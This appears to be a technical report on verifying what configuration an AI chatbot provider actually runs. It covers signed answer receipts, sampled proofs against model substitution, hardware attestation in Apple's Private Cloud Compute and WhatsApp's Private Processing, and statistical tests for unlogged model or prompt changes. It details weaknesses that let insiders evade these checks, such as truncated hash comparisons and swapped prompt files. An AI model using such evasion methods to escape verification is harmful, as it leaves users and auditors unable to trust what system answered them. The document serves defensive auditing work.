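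Keys are a bigger problem, because a thief with Fernhill's key could sign receipts for answers that Wren never gave and put any date on them. Flores distinguishes keys that a provider has retired from keys that may have been stolen. Receipts dated before a key's retirement stay valid, but a report of theft cancels every receipt the key ever signed. Fernhill could exploit this by reporting a theft whenever a receipt became embarrassing, and Flores concedes that outsiders couldn't tell a false report from a true one.

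Fernhill should log each receipt key and every change in its status. It could also build a Merkle tree from each hour's receipts and log the root, which would add only 24 entries a day. Alice's app would keep the proof that her receipt is in the tree. Someone who stole the key in March couldn't have added a receipt to a January tree, so the theft would be no reason to discard her January receipt.

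Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes replacing receipt keys at least monthly and removing each old key from the public list after about 30 days. This limits the damage if a key is stolen, but Alice would need Fernhill's private archive to verify her January receipt in the summer unless the keys were also in the log.

### Receipts that identify people

Receipts can be used to track people. If Fernhill used a separate signing key for each account, anyone who saw two of Alice's receipts could tell that they came from the same person. A tree head that Fernhill gave only to her would have the same effect. Fernhill should sign everyone's receipts with the same few logged keys, and Alice's app should accept only tree heads that monitors can also see.

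Tsyrulnikov and Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, both warn that the hash of a short or predictable request can reveal what Alice asked. As with Wren's threshold, the remedy is a secret salt. Alice's app sends it with the request, and both sides include it when they hash the request and the answer. Tsyrulnikov mentions the nonce as one possible salt, but this receipt contains the nonce, so anyone holding the receipt would have the salt too. If Alice later wants to prove what she asked, she hands over the salt with the text.

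Fernhill can still identify her by looking up the nonce in its own records. A journalist who published a full receipt would reveal her account to Fernhill. Showing the receipt privately to an independent reviewer would be safer, because the reviewer could confirm the contradiction without publishing the nonce.

### The 2026 drafts and current practice

The individual drafts differ in what they sign and in how much of the configuration they record.

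Chueayen's receipts cover the decision to allow or block a request, so they would also help a user whom Wren refused to answer. *PALA-1* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026) describes a format for robots and other devices that can't spare the power to sign every record. The format links records by hashes instead, so Alice would have no evidence if she held a single record without the rest of the sequence.

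| Draft | What it covers | What it records about the configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Flores | Each response | Model identifier |
| Sharif | Each response, linked to signed records of the deployment, weights and training data | Hash of the weights, deployment identifier |
| Tsyrulnikov | Each response made in hardware-protected software | Hash of the model, policy version |
| Chueayen | Each decision to allow or block a request | Model name, policy identifiers |
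| Sparysh and Verteletskyi | A whole sequence of events | Hashes of the model and the configuration |

Only the last has a field for a hash of the configuration, but it is also the only one that lacks a signature on each record. Tsyrulnikov omits a separate hash of the system prompt, which a later version may add. A provider could fairly easily combine these features by adding a log entry's hash to Flores's format.

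No major AI provider appears to offer receipts as of December 2026, though there is little direct evidence. Sharif wrote in March that no production system signed its outputs in a way that tied them to a model version and training data, but Sharif was proposing a scheme to do this and so had some interest in showing that none existed. Smaller projects have gone further. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which the operator signs the hashes of the request and output together with a model identifier, and which is designed to give identical output when a request is rerun in the same environment. Tsyrulnikov's company has tested its receipts on Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

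### Proving randomly chosen answers

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond signed assertions by making the server prove a random sample of its answers. Proving all of them would take far too much computation, but a provider that wants to save money by serving a cheaper model has to do so often, so the sample should catch it.

The method depends on logits, the scores from which a model chooses each next word. It works as follows:

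1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model it claims to run.
2. While answering, the server records its logits, or a shorter summary of them, at each choice. It returns a hash of these records with the answer, so it can't change them later.
3. An auditor sends questions that look like any user's. Once an answer arrives, the auditor reveals who it is and demands a proof.
4. The server reruns the answer on the full-precision model inside a proof system, forcing the same choice at every step. It proves how far the recorded logits were from the correct ones.

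Forcing the choices is necessary because tiny rounding differences can change one word, after which the two texts would diverge completely. The main measure of distance compares the probabilities p and q that the two runs give each word w:

TV(p, q) = ½ · Σ |p(w) − q(w)|

The distance is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. With Llama 3 70B, it exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps when an honest server used 16-bit numbers, 1.7% when the server used 8-bit numbers, and 11% when the server substituted the 8B model. The auditor flags an answer if the distance exceeds a set threshold at too many steps.

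The table gives the share of dishonest answers that Guo and colleagues could flag, as a range over three sets of questions.

| Claimed model | Served with 8-bit numbers | Replaced by a smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 5.3–9.7% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.3–3.6% | 96–97% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 2.0–5.0% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3.0–10.3% | Not tested |

A low detection rate is enough because the auditor can repeat the test. Guo and colleagues consider 3,000 audits a day and reject the provider if more than three answers are flagged. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the auditor can flag only 1% of those answers, the provider has at least a 30% chance of being rejected each day, and at most about a 1 in 44,000 chance of going a month without rejection. An honest provider would be rejected on fewer than one day in ten million. This figure is less certain because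 it assumes a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, which Guo and colleagues extrapolated from a few thousand answers.

Recording the logits reduced the servers' throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. The proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answers. If an answer takes five seconds, a proof takes at least 33 minutes, and producing 3,000 proofs a day would take about 70 machines, which a large provider can afford. The prototype ran its proofs inside an Intel protected environment, so the auditor still has to trust special hardware, even though the servers don't need any.

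The attack model fits a provider that cuts costs much better than one that manipulates people. It assumes that the provider cheats on at least 10% of requests and can't recognise the auditor. The journalist's lawsuit line affects one account and saves no money, so neither the sampling nor the economic argument covers it. Auditors also reveal themselves after each test, so they would need a steady supply of new accounts. The published hash covers the model but not a hidden system prompt, so a configuration log would need an extended version.

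Song's FlashProve-Next commits the provider to its hidden prompts, the model's weights and the rule for choosing words. It checks random parts of the computation within one answer, whereas IMMACULATE picks whole answers to check. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that a system could do both. So far, FlashProve-Next is practical only for small models. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds on a graphics processor, though checking it took 10 milliseconds.

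By default, Song's system accepts an answer even if the provider replaced just under half of its words. With that limit lowered to 10%, a proof requires about 6.6 times the resources, and Fernhill could still change one word in twenty, which is enough to describe a "serious" lawsuit as "minor".

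## Logs enforced by hardware attestation: Apple and WhatsApp

Proving an answer mathematically is still too slow for large models, so the two working systems closest to a configuration log rely on hardware attestation instead. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, and WhatsApp's Private Processing summarises a user's unread messages. Apple and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, built these systems mainly to keep users' data private, but in both systems the user's device also will not send data to a server running unlogged software, much as a browser rejects an unlogged certificate.

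### A request to Apple's servers

Suppose Alice asks her iPhone to summarise a long note. In the design that Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* set out before the service launched in 2024, the phone does the following:

1. It prepares a request containing the prompt, the model it wants and the settings for generating the answer.
2. It asks Apple's load balancer for servers. The load balancer suggests a small group that are probably free, without learning who is asking.
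3. It checks each server's certificate and attestation, including the hash of the loaded software, called a measurement.
4. It looks for that measurement among the releases in Apple's public append-only log.
5. It encrypts the request, and releases the key only to servers that passed both checks.

A server running an unlogged release can't get the key to decrypt a user's request, so Apple can't use that release to answer requests.

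Apple promises to publish the software image of each release within 90 days of logging it, or when related software updates become available, if that is sooner. Until then, outsiders have only a hash. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o was live for less than a week. With a release that short-lived, the log would preserve the evidence, but outsiders might be unable to examine it until long after the harm. Once an image is published, researchers can run it on a Mac in a test environment that Apple provides.

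The phone's checks also depend on the hardware being genuine. Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors further checks at the data centre. In *SOC 3* (2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's claims about its controls over PCC's provisioning system for the year to April 2026.

### Settings that change while a server is running

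Apple promised in 2024 that the attestation would include all code on a server, but that promise does not cover settings. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes to companies' online documents, captured a revised contents page of Apple's PCC security guide on July 7, 2026. The page lists a chapter on "runtime-configurable properties and cloud-distributed assets" that manage a server's behaviour between restarts, and an appendix of the services that use settings Apple can update at runtime.

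The contents page shows that such settings exist, but not whether phones can check them or whether the log records them. That chapter is the place to start for anyone judging PCC as a model for a configuration log. If a blocking threshold were a runtime setting outside the attestation and the log, Apple could raise it from 0.80 to 0.90 and every check on Alice's phone would still pass.

### What researchers could confirm

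Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software that Macs and iPhones use to contact PCC. They confirmed that the devices use the published protocol. They also found that a program on the device decides whether to send a task to the cloud, without telling the user. For example, proofreading a text stays on the device, while summarising it requires PCC. This routing rule is part of the configuration, but it is stored on the user's device rather than on Apple's servers.

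The researchers had to work from compiled programs because Apple publishes only part of the source code and does not offer reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the published source gets the same file as the company, byte for byte. Without reproducible builds, a researcher can confirm that a server runs a certain image, but not that the image came from the source Apple published.

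An experiment by Dittmar and colleagues shows that reading Apple's published source code can lead to the wrong conclusion about the live system. A device uses a long-lived token signed by Apple to prove that it may access PCC. The researchers overwrote the signature in a token with zeros, and PCC still answered the request. The published code contains a check that should have rejected the token, but the check appears to be inactive in production, perhaps because a setting switches it off or because the production software differs from the published source. The flaw concerns access to the service, not the attestation or the log, and an attacker would still need a valid one-time token.

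The researchers found the same model in every experiment they ran between December 2025 and early March 2026, although they note that a new one was announced in January. A general chatbot may change its prompt or routing several times a day, which would be a much harder test for a system like PCC.

### PCC on Google's servers

On June 8, 2026, Apple announced that it would run new AI workloads on Google's cloud, taking PCC outside its own data centres for the first time. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the original requirements, including that outside researchers can verify the company's promises. The new platform uses Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Titan security chip in place of Apple's own chips. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, describe it as a joint project of Apple and Google, and Google Cloud adds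 that the two companies made the software on the host machines open source.

Phones that use these servers depend on security hardware from several manufacturers, and a serious flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware might defeat the checks. But the extension makes PCC a more practical precedent for a company like Fernhill, because other AI providers can buy or rent Intel and NVIDIA hardware, whereas Apple keeps its server chips for itself.

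Google also has its own private AI service, Private AI Compute. It is separate from the servers Google hosts for Apple, so Apple's log is not evidence that Google's service has a comparable log.

### How WhatsApp logs a system prompt

Private Processing is the closer precedent in one respect, because Meta logs the hashes of the service's system prompts. The three prompts are for summarising long conversations, summarising short ones, and instructing a second model that checks whether each summary meets Meta's standards.

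Two security firms reviewed the service for Meta in 2025, before its launch. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, reported for NCC Group after 115 person-days of work. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, reported for Trail of Bits after 12 engineer-weeks. Between them, they describe how an artefact, meaning a file or set of files that Meta logs, gets from Meta to a check on the user's phone:

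1. Meta finishes the artefact, for example a new set of prompts, and submits its hash to Cloudflare.
2. Cloudflare signs and publishes a record containing the hash, the time, a sequence number called an epoch, and a namespace, which is a label for the type of artefact.
3. Meta copies the artefact and its signed record to a confidential virtual machine, a protected environment whose memory an AMD processor encrypts.
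4. The machine compares the artefact's hash with the signed record before loading it.
5. When a phone connects, the machine sends an attestation of its software and the signed record for that software. The phone checks AMD's and Cloudflare's signatures and compares the hashes. If anything is wrong, it closes the connection before sending any messages.

The phone checks only the first machine, called the orchestrator. The orchestrator checks the machines that run the models, so the user relies on its software to do this properly. The attested software also includes the code that inserts a user's messages into the prompt. Meta therefore can't quietly change that code to add extra instructions like those xAI's code added to Grok's prompt in July 2025.

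Meta makes the virtual machine images and application software available to anyone who accepts its terms. It shows the prompt text and model weights only to reviewers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Bakos Lang and colleagues read the prompts and judged them fit for their purpose. If Meta changes a prompt later, the public will see a new hash but will need another reviewer to find out what changed. The reviewers therefore recommended a precise procedure for repeated reviews. They also suggested leaving copies of the private artefacts with a third party, so that someone could later prove what the machines had been running.

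### What the two reviews found

Bakos Lang and colleagues reported 21 findings. By the end of the review, Meta had fixed 16, accepted the risk of four and left one open. Hess and colleagues reported 28, of which Meta resolved 16, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved. The table lists the problems that most affect the log, how each team rated them, and their status after the fix reviews of spring 2025.

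| Problem | Bakos Lang and colleagues | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing checked the age of a signed record | Medium, fixed | Informational, resolved |
| Nothing checked the namespace | Low, fixed | High, resolved |
| Phones skipped the check if no record arrived | Low, fixed | Not listed |
| The service started even after a failed check | Not listed | Low, resolved |
| Hashes of private artefacts ignored file names | Not listed | Low, unresolved |
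| The log depends on one honest company | Discussed without a rating | Informational, unresolved |
| Outsiders can't reproduce the software images | Discussed without a rating | High, partly resolved |

The two teams rated the namespace problem very differently, so the ratings are only a rough guide to how much each flaw would matter in a configuration log.

Cloudflare's records included a time, but the phones didn't check it, so they would have accepted an old image with a known security hole. Meta could have blocked such an image by updating the app, but an update can take up to three months to reach everyone. By April 2025, Meta had made all records expire after 90 days. Hess and colleagues, who had suggested 24 hours, later reported that the limit varied by type of artefact and was three weeks for virtual machine images.

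Expiry also requires a clock that the attacker doesn't control. A confidential virtual machine gets the time from its host computer, and an attacker who controls the host could set the date back to make an expired record look current. Meta's machines therefore use the later of their own time and the time on the user's phone. Fernhill would need a similar precaution if its log entries expired, because it controls the clocks on its own servers.

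Cloudflare keeps several logs for Meta, each identified by a namespace. Nothing checked the namespace, so an engineer could have registered a malicious image in an unmonitored test log, and phones would have accepted it. Someone could also have redirected private messages to a genuine machine meant for another job, perhaps one that stores its input because it expects only public data. Meta then gave phones lists of trusted namespaces for each type of machine. Bakos Lang and colleagues consider this enough as long as the lists don't overlap, but Hess and colleagues still recommended that clients be able to request one specific type of machine.

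Two checks in Meta's system detected problems but did not stop the system from running. If a server sent no signed record, the phone's software noted its absence and carried on. A comment in the code already said to remove this exception. On the servers, a program checked prompts and weights before the main service started, but the service did not depend on the result. When Hess and colleagues altered an artefact, the program reported an error and the service started anyway. Meta fixed both problems. Tests that use only valid files would not have revealed either one, so anyone building a configuration log should also test with missing, altered and expired entries.

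**File names left out of the hash.** Meta hashed each file in a private artefact separately, put the hashes in alphabetical order of file name, and hashed the result. The names themselves were not part of the hash. Hess and colleagues give an example with two prompt files, which would let an insider swap one prompt for another:

| | First file | Second file |
|---|---|---|
| Logged version | `summarize_long_conversations.json` contains the long prompt | `summarize_short_conversations.json` contains the short prompt |
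| Altered version | `ignored.json` contains the long prompt | `summarize_long_conversations.json` contains the short prompt |

Both versions have the same hash, but in the second the machine would use the short prompt for long conversations. The review's summary lists this problem as resolved, while its detailed results list it as unresolved. Meta replied that its private artefacts can't run unmeasured code, and that code review and access controls make the attack less feasible. That may be adequate for protecting messages, but the flaw would be serious in a configuration log because one entry could stand for two different live configurations. A simple fix is to package the files together with their names and hash the package.

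Hess and colleagues call Cloudflare's record a public append-only ledger in their summary, but they found that its structure did not enforce this. Cloudflare signed each epoch separately, so it could have shown different records to different people, and two researchers could have detected this only by comparing every epoch. Bakos Lang and colleagues similarly concluded that the system did not appear to use a Merkle tree, even though Meta's documents called the signed records "inclusion proofs".

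As a first step, Hess and colleagues proposed linking the epochs. If D(X) is the log's digest at epoch X and T(X+1) is the next artefact's hash, then

D(X+1) = SHA256(D(X), T(X+1))

Two people with the same latest digest would then know they had the same history. The longer-term recommendation was a Merkle tree. Meta replied that cheating already required two companies to cooperate, and that future versions would not rely on trusting any particular third party.

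When the review began, Meta's engineers compiled one of the startup programs by hand. Hess and colleagues describe how an insider could have altered it to compare only the first four bytes of a 32-byte hash. An ordinary computer can quickly make the roughly 4.3 billion attempts needed to find a malicious file that matches four bytes. Phones would have accepted the logged image containing the altered program, and reviewers would probably never have noticed the change. Meta has since automated its builds and recorded where their components come from, but outsiders still could not reproduce the complete images at the time of the final review. Hess and colleagues also asked Meta to commit to a maximum delay between logging an image and publishing it, as Apple does.

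### Settings and chips outside the measurement

The orchestrator also received settings from its host, including network addresses and port numbers, that the attestation did not cover. Bakos Lang and colleagues recommended that attestation cover the machine's complete configuration. Meta considered this impractical because the settings reveal details of its internal network and can change quickly. Instead, the machine now accepts only a fixed list of settings, each at most 50 characters long, and rejects characters that could be used to insert commands.

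Meta's method is reasonable for a port number, but it wouldn't work for a blocking threshold. Both 0.80 and 0.90 are short, harmless-looking values, and a reader of the log wants to know which one was set. Fernhill would have to include every setting that affects answers in the logged configuration and could use Meta's method only for the others.

Attestation also needs a reliable list of hardware. Each AMD processor signs attestations with its own key, and phones originally accepted a key from any genuine AMD processor. Academics have extracted such a key from a chip at low cost. An attacker who did the same could run a fake server with a convincing attestation, but would also have to break into part of Meta's network to receive any messages. Meta now publishes the identities of its approved processors in a Cloudflare log. Hess and colleagues rated the problem partly resolved, because outsiders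 can't verify that the listed processors are intact. They also found that the service had turned on the GPUs' protected mode without checking the GPUs' attestations. Until Meta fixed this, an insider could have inserted a device that posed as a protected GPU and recorded the data.

Most of the open findings concern privacy, such as the possibility of learning about a summary from its length. Meta also accepted some risks inside the virtual machines, including that an intruder could temporarily modify a file system.

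### Hiding who is asking

Apple and Meta hide the sender of each request from their own servers, which is the protection the journalist in Utrecht would need. Both use Oblivious HTTP, which sends each request through a relay that another company runs. Fastly runs WhatsApp's relay and can see the phone's IP address but can't read the request. Meta's gateway receives the request without the address and can't decrypt the messages, because the phone has encrypted them separately for the orchestrator.

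The servers still need to know that a request comes from a legitimate user, and both systems use blind signatures for this. The phone disguises a random token, the company signs the disguised token, and the phone removes the disguise. The signature remains valid, but the company can't connect the token with the person who requested it. Apple's phones also encrypt each request for only a few servers, so an attacker who took over one server could read only a small share of all requests.

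The way keys are distributed can undo this anonymity. WhatsApp's phones originally got the gateway's encryption key from Meta, which could have given the journalist a unique key and recognised every request she encrypted with it. Fastly now distributes the keys in signed files that expire quickly. Hess and colleagues found similar problems with the keys for the tokens, which Meta fixed, but the possibility of targeting people by region remained unresolved.

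PCC has a related weakness. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's one-time tokens contain a value that links them to the device's long-lived token. Someone with both tokens and this value could tell which requests belong together. Apple reduces the risk by giving all three only to the server that processes the request. The researchers also used the same "one-time" token between two and five times.

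Relays don't protect a user if the relay company and the provider cooperate, and they can't remove identifying details from the request itself. WhatsApp's requests include the user's country and the names of people in the conversation.

### What a general chatbot would need to add

The two systems cover different parts of a configuration:

| Part | Private Cloud Compute | Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
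| Server software | Logged, with images published within 90 days | Logged, with images available to the public |
| Model weights | Protected in the same way as code | Hash logged, with files for reviewers only |
| Prompt | Sent by the device in the 2024 design | Hash logged, with text for reviewers only |
| Runtime settings | Supported, with coverage by the log unclear | Restricted in form for network settings |

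Fernhill would have to cover Wren's prompts, classifiers, thresholds, routing rules and tool descriptions with one log entry. It could do this by extending Meta's method. The protected machine would load the configuration in entry 231, hash it, and check the entry's inclusion proof and witness signatures. AMD's attestation has a free field, where WhatsApp's machines put a hash of their encryption key. Wren's machine could use the same field for a hash of both its key and entry 231, so Alice's app could check the two together.

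The same machine could generate the key that signs Wren's receipts. Fernhill's staff could not then sign a receipt for entry 230 while the machine was using entry 231, provided the published software allowed only truthful receipts and the hardware was sound. Such a receipt would be much stronger evidence than one Fernhill signs on an ordinary server, although attested software can still misbehave.

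WhatsApp's machines check their private files when they start, but Fernhill can't restart its whole fleet for each of 400 changes a day. Its machines would instead have to load new entries while running and produce a new attestation each time. That seems feasible, since WhatsApp's machines already include a fresh random number from the phone in their attestations.

Fernhill would also have to protect every machine that influences an answer. Apple and Meta do this by having one protected machine check the next. A web search or another company's tool would still be outside the protected system, so Wren's receipt could identify the tool but not prove what software it ran. Apple seems to be working on part of this problem, because the contents page that ConductAtlas captured lists chapters on agents that call tools and on conversations with limited memory between requests.

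Model size is another obstacle. When NCC Group reviewed WhatsApp's service, the service summarised messages with Llama 3 8B, which is small enough to fit on one GPU. Larger models have to be split across several GPUs, and Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that the link between GPUs in WhatsApp's system was not encrypted. Exploiting this would require physical access and special equipment, and they considered it improbable.

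People who use Wren in a browser are harder to protect. Apple and WhatsApp build their checks into software already on the device, which researchers can examine. Fernhill sends its web page again on every visit, so it could send one person a page that skips the checks. Those users would need an app or a browser extension, preferably from an independent organisation. Business customers could run their own checking software.

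Fernhill wouldn't have to copy the privacy rules of PCC and Private Processing, which delete each request after answering it. Chatbots usually keep conversations so that users can return to them, and a protected machine can prove which configuration it loaded whether or not Fernhill stores the conversation. Anonymity is harder to combine with accounts, payments and saved memories. Fernhill could offer an anonymous mode without these features. The journalist could then compare Wren's answers in that mode with those she gets when logged in.

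## Testing for unlogged changes from outside

Hardware attestation can stop Wren from running an unlogged configuration, but only if Fernhill installs it. Without Fernhill's help, outsiders can still test whether the log is complete by asking Wren the same questions repeatedly. If the answers change while the log shows no configuration change, the log may have a missing or false entry.

The difficulty is that Wren's answers vary anyway. The tester has to show that they changed by more than chance allows.

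### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat detecting a change as a two-sample problem. The tester sends the same prompts at two times, collects several answers to each, and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same system. If the model's weights are public, the tester can generate the reference answers from their own copy instead.

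The test needs a kernel k, which is a score for how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both answers have the same token (a word or part of a word), and score answers to different prompts as 0. The distance between the two sets is then

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 · E[k(a, b)]

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Here a and a′ are two answers from the first set, b and b′ are two from the second, and E is the average over all such pairs. If nothing has changed, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, so the distance is close to zero.

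Suppose the prompt is "Name a colour", and Wren answers "blue" 80% of the time and "red" 20%. Two such answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. After an unlogged change, Wren gives each answer half the time. Two new answers then match with probability 0.5, as do an old answer and a new one. The distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

With only a few answers, the distance will rarely be exactly zero even if nothing changed. A permutation test shows how large it can get by chance:

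1. Put all the answers in one pool.
2. Deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the distance between the groups.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Count how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one. If this happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, conclude at the 5% level that the answers changed.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, about ten answers to each, and at most 50 tokens per answer. They tried the test on models with watermarked outputs and on quantised models, whose weights use fewer bits to save memory and computing. The median power, meaning the chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%, but it varied widely between models. With 8-bit weights, the test always detected the change to Llama 3 70B but detected the change to Llama 3.1 8B only 8% of the time, hardly more than the 5% expected by chance. The kernel also compares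 each position separately, so it can miss a change in how words combine.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) for four Llama models. Eleven of the endpoints, run by several of the nine companies surveyed, gave answers that did not match those produced by the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar. One of those colleagues, Liang, co-founded Together AI, which was among the companies that passed every test, though none of the companies saw the results before publication.

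### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to defeat such tests. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style scored about 50% at telling quantised models from the originals, the same as guessing. Model equality testing failed when the provider mixed answers from the original and quantised models. When only 20% came from the 8-bit model, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which is also its false alarm rate.

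Some services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the chances the model gives to possible next tokens. These contain much more information than the token the model picks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in return, and compares the average log probabilities at two times. The test can detect very small changes, but only 23% of the endpoints the study could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

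*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement with a method called B3IT. It uses prompts for which the model's two most probable first tokens are almost tied. The tester sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to zero. Tiny numerical differences between runs then decide which of the tied tokens appears, so both turn up over repeated requests. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

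B3IT uses five such prompts and collects three answers to each. A single prompt would be unreliable, because an unchanged model that is equally likely to return either of two tokens will return the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000.

The table compares the methods on models that the researchers altered, often very slightly. The AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for a year of hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices.

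| Method | What it needs | Yearly cost | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice algebra questions | Text | $332 | 0.88 |
| Model equality testing | Text | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| B3IT | Text at temperature zero | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The B3IT figures in the last row come from the later study, which used more models, so they are not strictly comparable with the other rows. In that study, a temperature-zero version of model equality testing reached 0.61 for the same $2.20 and needed $67 to reach 0.88.

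B3IT found near-ties at only 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints, and it failed at two others because the service hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. The tester may also have to search for new near-ties after a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes an alternative that uses the same prompts for all models and compares the meaning of the answers.

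The most recent test, which works on current models, comes from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and checks whether resellers supply the model a customer pays for. It repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in how often they pick each option. Five prompts with 50 answers each make 250 requests, which cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models priced in the paper. For these four, which include Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time about whether the answers came from the same model or one of 15 others. Running it daily would cost between $1 and $18 a year, so money is no longer much of an obstacle.

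### Which changes a test can detect

Replacing the whole model is the easiest change to detect. Tests can also detect small changes to the weights. B3IT had an AUC of 0.87 for models given a single step of extra training. Tests detect quantisation less reliably, as the results for the Llama models show.

Detection of prompt edits is harder to predict. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed its system prompt or settings in 26 ways. Minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, triggered the test for Claude Sonnet 5.5 at most 31% of the time. For DeepSeek Flash, moderate changes, such as asking for lowercase answers, triggered it at least 99% of the time. But some of the changes they classed as large never triggered it for Claude or DeepSeek.

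An edit about one subject may not change answers about other subjects. Fernhill's line recommending a partner pharmacy would probably not affect which colour Wren picks, so a tester checking for hidden advertising has to ask about medicines. A quicker check is to look at the input token count that many services report with each answer. If the count includes the hidden prompt, one request is enough to show that the prompt got longer. Fernhill could defeat this check by leaving the hidden prompt out of the count.

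Researchers who audit resellers regard sensitivity to prompts as a flaw, because it can lead them to accuse an honest company of swapping the model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added system prompts to five unchanged models, and model equality testing reported a different model 67% of the time. The paper's own test, which looks at which of several equivalent tools a model chooses, such as three calendars, was wrong 7% of the time. *KBF* (2026) tests the limits of a model's knowledge for a similar reason.

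For a configuration log, the 67% are correct detections, because Fernhill has to log prompt edits too. Running both kinds of test makes sense because the combined results can suggest what changed. If the wording of Wren's answers changes but its choice of tools doesn't, a prompt edit is more likely than a new model, although behaviour alone can't prove which component changed.

A change to a threshold that affects only rare requests is the hardest to detect, and none of these studies tested one. Suppose Fernhill secretly lowers Wren's blocking threshold from 0.90 to 0.85, and one ordinary request in 10,000 scores between the two. A test with 250 different ordinary questions has a 2.5% chance of including at least one such request. The tester needs questions written to probe the threshold, such as a series on one subject that runs from harmless to plainly dangerous. The tester can tell that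 something has changed if Wren used to refuse from the seventh question on and now refuses from the fifth.

Such a series looks like an attack, though, and could get the tester's account suspended. Publishing it would also show attackers roughly where the threshold is. The escrow reviewers are better placed to run this test, because they know the logged threshold and can ask Fernhill for the classifier's scores.

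Faults that affect few requests are also easy to miss. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 would at first have affected about two answers in a test of 250. At its peak it affected 16% of requests, which is still a smaller share than the one at which Cai and colleagues found model equality testing useless for detecting quantisation.

### Running a test against the log

Suppose a researcher wants to check the log for Wren's API. The steps would be:

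1. **Find two periods with the same logged configuration.** One unbroken interval is simplest, but if Fernhill makes ten changes a day to each service, the average interval lasts only 2.4 hours. Two separate periods will do if all the hashes in their entries match, for example before a change and after its rollback.
2. **Collect a large reference sample in the first period.** The researcher can't go back later for more answers from the old configuration. Miao and colleagues collected 1,000 answers to each of their five prompts, at a cost of $0.06 to $0.96 per model.
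3. **Test in the second period**, with the same prompts, settings, region and type of account.
4. **Confirm a positive result with fresh answers**, at another hour and from another account. The answers that raised the alarm don't count again.
5. **Rule out variants.** If the log shows several configurations live at once, the researcher may have moved from one to another. Signed receipts would settle this, since the researcher could compare only answers with the same entry number.
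6. **Rule out noise**, by checking how much the answers differ within a single period.
7. **Look for a late entry, then ask Fernhill**, giving it the prompts, answers and times.

Step 6 needs care because a model's calculations depend slightly on the chip it runs on and the other requests the server is processing. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services that offered the same models, at settings meant to remove all randomness, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies. One changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the configuration changed. Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when the gap in log probabilities exceeded its usual level by 12 standard deviations.

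Noise can also come from the configuration itself. Wren's prompt template has a slot for the date, so some answers may shift at midnight without any change to the template. Entry 212 has no field for hardware, so if Fernhill moved Wren to different chips, the test might give a positive result even though no required entry was missing.

OpenAI provides a field called `system_fingerprint` that is meant to identify the system behind an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, analysed 69,600 fingerprint values for six model names over two months. None of the names, including those with a fixed date, had a fingerprint stable enough to identify one configuration. If Fernhill offered such a field, a new value during an unchanged interval would be a good reason to run a full test. But if the value changed as often as OpenAI's, it would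 be of little use as evidence.

The last step has rarely produced an explanation. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues watched 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with public weights. Of the four companies they had asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. In the later study, Chauvin and colleagues found eight changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days. A public changelog directly confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

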